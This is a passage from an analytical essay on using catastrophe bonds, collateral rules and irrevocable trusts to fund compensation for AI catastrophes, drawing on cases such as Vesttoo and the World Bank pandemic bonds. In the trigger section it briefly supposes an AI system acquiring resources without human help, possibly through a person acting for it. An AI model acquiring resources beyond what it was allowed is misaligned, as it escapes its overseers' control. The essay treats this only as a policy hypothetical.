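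A sponsor with a valid claim would have faced the same shortfall. If a $20 billion bond for an AI developer had collateral worth 28 cents on the dollar, as Ajax's turned out to be, victims would get $5.6 billion.

The market fixed this problem fairly quickly. Investors bought no new catastrophe bonds between September 2008 and January 2009, and when they returned, Treasury money market funds became the usual collateral. Artemis found no new bond that used a total return swap after 2009. S&P now requires any money market fund that holds the collateral to have its top fund rating, AAAm. If the fund loses that rating, the special company has five business days to move the money. If a bond supplies a fifth or more of certain funds' assets, S&P also wants extra cash worth 0.5% of the bond, or $100 million for a $20 billion bond.

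These are useful rules, and a legislator could copy them without requiring a rating. The simplest version would allow only short-term Treasury securities, held by a custodian in the name of the special company or a trust.

#### The forged letters of credit

Vesttoo, an Israeli start-up, matched insurers that wanted to pass on risk with investors willing to take it. Its deals were private reinsurance contracts, not catastrophe bonds, but they also relied on collateral, mostly letters of credit. In 2023 insurers discovered that many of the letters were forgeries. Most bore the name of China Construction Bank, which had not issued them, and their face value totaled billions of dollars. Vesttoo filed for bankruptcy that August, and insurers that had relied on the letters had to find other collateral or take back the risk.

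China Construction Bank was solvent throughout. An agency could have rated it correctly, and the insurers would still have had nothing to collect because the letters were forged. Like AM Best, S&P does not audit the information it gets, so a rating would not have been the right protection. To catch a forged letter, someone has to ask the bank, using contact details that did not come from whoever supplied the letter. A regulator should do this for every letter of credit behind an AI guarantee, including the $3.6 billion letters that members of a developers' mutual might provide.

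### Triggers that pay late or not at all

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance-Linked Securities and Catastrophe Bonds* (2022) describes four kinds of trigger. An indemnity trigger depends on the sponsor's actual losses. The others depend on the industry's total losses, the losses a model predicts for the event, or a physical measurement such as wind speed. The last kind, called parametric, carries the most basis risk, which is the risk that the payout will not match the loss.

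Bonds with parametric triggers can pay very quickly. After an earthquake in 2017, Mexico received $150 million in five weeks. The Chicago Fed calculated that bonds with parametric or industry-loss triggers paid about three months after the loss on average, compared with two to three years for indemnity triggers. But sponsors mostly choose accuracy over speed. Artemis (2026) found that nearly 78% of the cover issued so far in 2026 had an indemnity trigger.

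The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how a parametric trigger can fail. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of bonds to raise emergency money for poor countries during outbreaks. The bonds would pay only if deaths reached set minimums and the disease had spread across borders. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because fewer than 20 people had died in a second country.

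COVID-19 did meet the conditions, but only once 12 weeks had passed and cases were still growing fast enough. Investors then lost $132.5 million, all of the $95 million riskier class and a sixth of the $225 million safer one. Artemis reports that payment took about three weeks from when the conditions were met. By then the virus had reached almost every country, so the money came too late to stop the outbreak early, as it was meant to. The World Bank later dropped its plan for a second set of bonds.

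The collateral was sound and the money went where the contract required, but the contract set the payout for the wrong time. No solvency rater would have objected, because the terms did not put anyone's solvency in doubt.

#### What would trigger an AI bond?

A catastrophe bond for hurricanes can pay out when wind speed passes a set level, but AI catastrophes have no obvious equivalent measure. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) discusses three possible triggers. One based on damages awarded by courts would be accurate but slow. A parametric trigger might be an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without human help. The bond could also pay out based on the industry's total losses from AI, which would avoid arguments about which developer was to blame but would make developers pay for one another's failures.

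A reader commenting on the AI Frontiers article points out that these triggers would be hard to write. For instance, the resources might be in an account held by a person acting for the AI system. An industry-loss trigger would still need a rule for deciding which losses AI caused.

Reti and Weil suggest combining two triggers. Money would go into escrow as soon as someone detected a specified technical failure, and victims would get it once a court confirmed liability. This would secure the money early, but victims would still have to wait for the court, and lawsuits over an AI catastrophe could easily outlast the bond. Avalon Re, a bond that covered casualty losses for an insurer of oil companies, took nearly three years to pay $12.7 million.

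Bonds with indemnity triggers deal with slow claims by setting a final date. In the actuaries' example, an insurer's bond pays 60% of its hurricane losses between $800 million and $1 billion. By the final date the insurer has paid $810 million of claims, but an outside actuary certifies that the total will reach $900 million, so the bond pays $60 million instead of $6 million. An actuary can estimate this total because claims for hurricane damage to houses follow a familiar pattern. If an AI developer had lost $5 billion of lawsuits by the final date and faced another $50 billion, no actuary could predict with much confidence how much of the $50 billion it would lose. A law should therefore keep the collateral locked up until the courts have finished, even though investors would charge for the delay.

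### How Reti and Weil would price the bond

In Reti and Weil's proposal, developers would sponsor the bonds themselves, and regulators could make a minimum amount of cover a condition of a licence. They assume an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year. Investors also want to be paid for uncertainty, so the developer pays a multiple of the expected loss on top. With a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is

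2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

Reti and Weil think each of five large developers could afford about $10 million a year, or $50 million a year in total. At a 14% coupon, that supports about $350 million of collateral, and at 10% it supports $500 million. They regard this as a minimum and expect that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is only a quarter of the illustrative $20 billion.

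The 2% is a guess, which affects the developer's bill but not the money available for victims. 

#### The safety index

A catastrophe bond moves the loss from the developer to investors, which could make the developer less careful. Reti and Weil would counter this with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. Every developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on its score. Reti and Weil expect the index to draw on tests by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They would also require developers to disclose risk data and accept outside audits.

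How much this would influence developers depends on the size of the bond. If five developers shared $500 million of cover equally, a coupon one percentage point lower would save each of them $1 million a year. On a $20 billion bond, the same reduction would save a developer $200 million a year, enough to pay for the safety measure in the earlier example of a judgment-proof developer.

The index would also reintroduce a rater, because its compiler would decide how much each developer paid. If the developers chose or funded the compiler, it would have the same conflicts of interest as any paid auditor.

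### Letting developers write their own triggers

A second proposal, for "AI risk bonds", would have each developer define its own trigger before selling the bond. Independent auditors would grade the trigger and the developer's risk management, and investors would use the grades to decide what yield to demand.

A small economic model supports the idea. An investor can buy a safe asset or the bond, and loses everything on the bond if the AI system's impact is worse than a threshold, *τ*. Investors believe that the impact has an average of *μ* and a spread of *s*, where a larger spread means more uncertainty. If it follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, the chance of losing the money is

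*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((*μ* − *τ*)/*s*)).

The yield settles at the level where a cautious investor is indifferent between the two assets, so it rises with *p*. Investors therefore accept a lower yield if they expect the system to do more good or less harm on average. They also accept a lower yield if they become less uncertain about its impact, as long as they expect that impact to be better than the threshold.

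If *μ* is 0, *s* is 1 and *τ* is −4, the chance of a loss is 1.8%. That chance falls to 0.7% if the developer makes its system safer and *μ* rises to 1, or if it explains its system better and *s* falls to 0.8. Either change would be a good reason for a lower yield.

But the chance also falls to 0.7% if the developer moves *τ* to −5, so that only a worse disaster releases the money. This makes victims less likely to be paid without making the system any safer. The proposal relies on investors to demand higher yields for weak triggers. They probably would if the trigger were vague, because they couldn't tell when they might lose their money, but a narrow trigger benefits them by making that loss less likely. A regulator would therefore have to write or at least approve the trigger.

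In the model, the yield also depends on what investors believe, so a reassuring but wrong report would lower it as much as a real improvement in safety would.

### The price of a $20 billion bond

A developer would pay between $2 billion and $2.8 billion a year for $20 billion of catastrophe bond cover at Reti and Weil's coupon. The expected loss accounts for only $400 million of that, and the rest compensates investors for uncertainty and for tying up their capital. Ordinary insurance would cost no more than the cheapest such bond, even at the top of Trout's price range.

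Investors in ordinary catastrophe bonds accept much less. In November 2025, according to Artemis, the market paid 4.88% above the return on collateral, about twice the expected loss of 2.33%. The AI bond would pay five to seven times its expected loss. One reason for the higher multiple is that an AI catastrophe would probably lower technology share prices at the same time as bondholders lost money, whereas hurricanes have little effect on share prices. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

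A $20 billion bond would also equal almost a third of the existing market. The largest catastrophe bond issued in 2020 was for $775 million, so reaching $20 billion would take 26 bonds of that size. Hedge funds and pension funds have far more than $20 billion, but they would have to be willing to take on this risk. Catastrophe bonds usually pay out only once, so a developer that had just caused a disaster would have to sell a new bond to restore its cover.

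### Can bond prices reveal the risk?

Reti and Weil argue that catastrophe bonds would be informative even if nobody bought them, because investors' refusal to buy at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

Trout and colleagues are more doubtful. They accept that a bond market might pool scattered private information, but note that the product is complex and that developers know far more about their systems than investors do. They argue that bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits, because someone would still have to assess the risk before a bond was issued. Weil also contributed to the study, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all its claims.

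Cyber risk offers a partial test. Insurers have claims data and commercial models for it, but Trout and colleagues put catastrophe bonds at only about 0.5% of the cyber market. They attribute this to the cost of full collateral. The small share therefore does not prove that investors know too little, but it leaves few prices to learn from. No cyber bond appears in Artemis' list of bonds that have cost investors money, so losses have not yet tested those prices.

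Prices in the wider market also move for reasons unrelated to risk. AM Best found that the average spread on new bonds fell by 0.96 percentage points between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while their average expected loss rose by 0.30 points. It attributed the difference to abundant capital and growing exposure. A regulator looking only at prices would have concluded that the bonds had become safer.

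Suppose an AI bond sold at a coupon of 12%. Under Reti and Weil's formula, a multiple of 5 would imply an expected loss of 2%, and a multiple of 2 would imply 4%. Both multiples are within the historical range for catastrophe bonds. If the bond didn't sell at all, the cause might be high risk, a badly written trigger or investors' fear that technology shares would fall.

Comparing developers would be more useful. If two of them sold bonds with identical triggers and collateral in the same week, and one paid 14% while the other paid 10%, most of the uncertainty common to both would cancel out. The difference would still reflect only what investors could see, which would not normally include the unpublished evidence that METR saw at Anthropic.

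### Cash in a trust

A rich developer could set aside $20 billion of its own money instead of raising it from investors. The safest way is usually an irrevocable trust, in which the developer transfers the money to a trustee, who holds legal title to it for future victims. In an American bankruptcy, creditors can generally reach only what the company still owns. If the developer has kept a right to any leftover money, its creditors can take over that right, but they must wait until the victims' claims are settled.

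This works only if the developer has given up control of the money. If the developer can withdraw it at will, its creditors probably can too. A bankruptcy court can also reverse some payments that a company made shortly before it failed, especially if it was already insolvent, so a regulator should require the deposit before the developer releases a model rather than wait for signs of trouble. An ordinary escrow agreement can give similar protection, but that protection depends more on the agreement's wording.

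A trust that keeps its cash in a bank account could lose money if the bank fails, because American deposit insurance ordinarily covers only $250,000 per depositor. If a custodian holds Treasury securities for the trust instead, the securities do not belong to the custodian and should remain the trust's if the custodian fails. The trust then does not depend on a guarantor's solvency, although auditors and lawyers would still have to check the custody arrangements.

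The main cost is the return the developer gives up. Suppose the $20 billion trust earns 3.8% a year, about what catastrophe bond collateral earned in late 2025, and the developer could have earned 10% by investing the money in its own business. The trust then costs the developer 6.2% of $20 billion, or $1.24 billion a year. If the developer would otherwise have kept the money in safe securities, it gives up almost no return.

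A fair comparison with the bond must also count the expected loss, since a catastrophe would use up the developer's own money instead of investors'. At 2% a year, that adds $400 million, for a total of $1.64 billion, which is still less than the bond's $2 billion to $2.8 billion. The bond becomes cheaper only if the developer can earn more than about 12% on its own money with a 10% coupon, or about 16% with a 14% coupon. A fast-growing start-up may well expect to earn that much, and it may not have $20 billion. Anthropic, however, could have funded the trust with about 15% of its cash.

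The trust also leaves the developer with a reason to be careful, without needing a safety index, because the developer loses its own $20 billion if something goes wrong. That incentive is capped at $20 billion, however large the disaster.

A developer that cannot afford the whole deposit at once could build it up over time. Payments of $2 billion a year, the lower price of the bond, would reach $20 billion in about nine years at 3.8% interest. If a catastrophe happened in the second year, the trust would hold only about $4 billion, so the developer would also need a bond or insurance to cover the shortfall, which would shrink as the trust grew.
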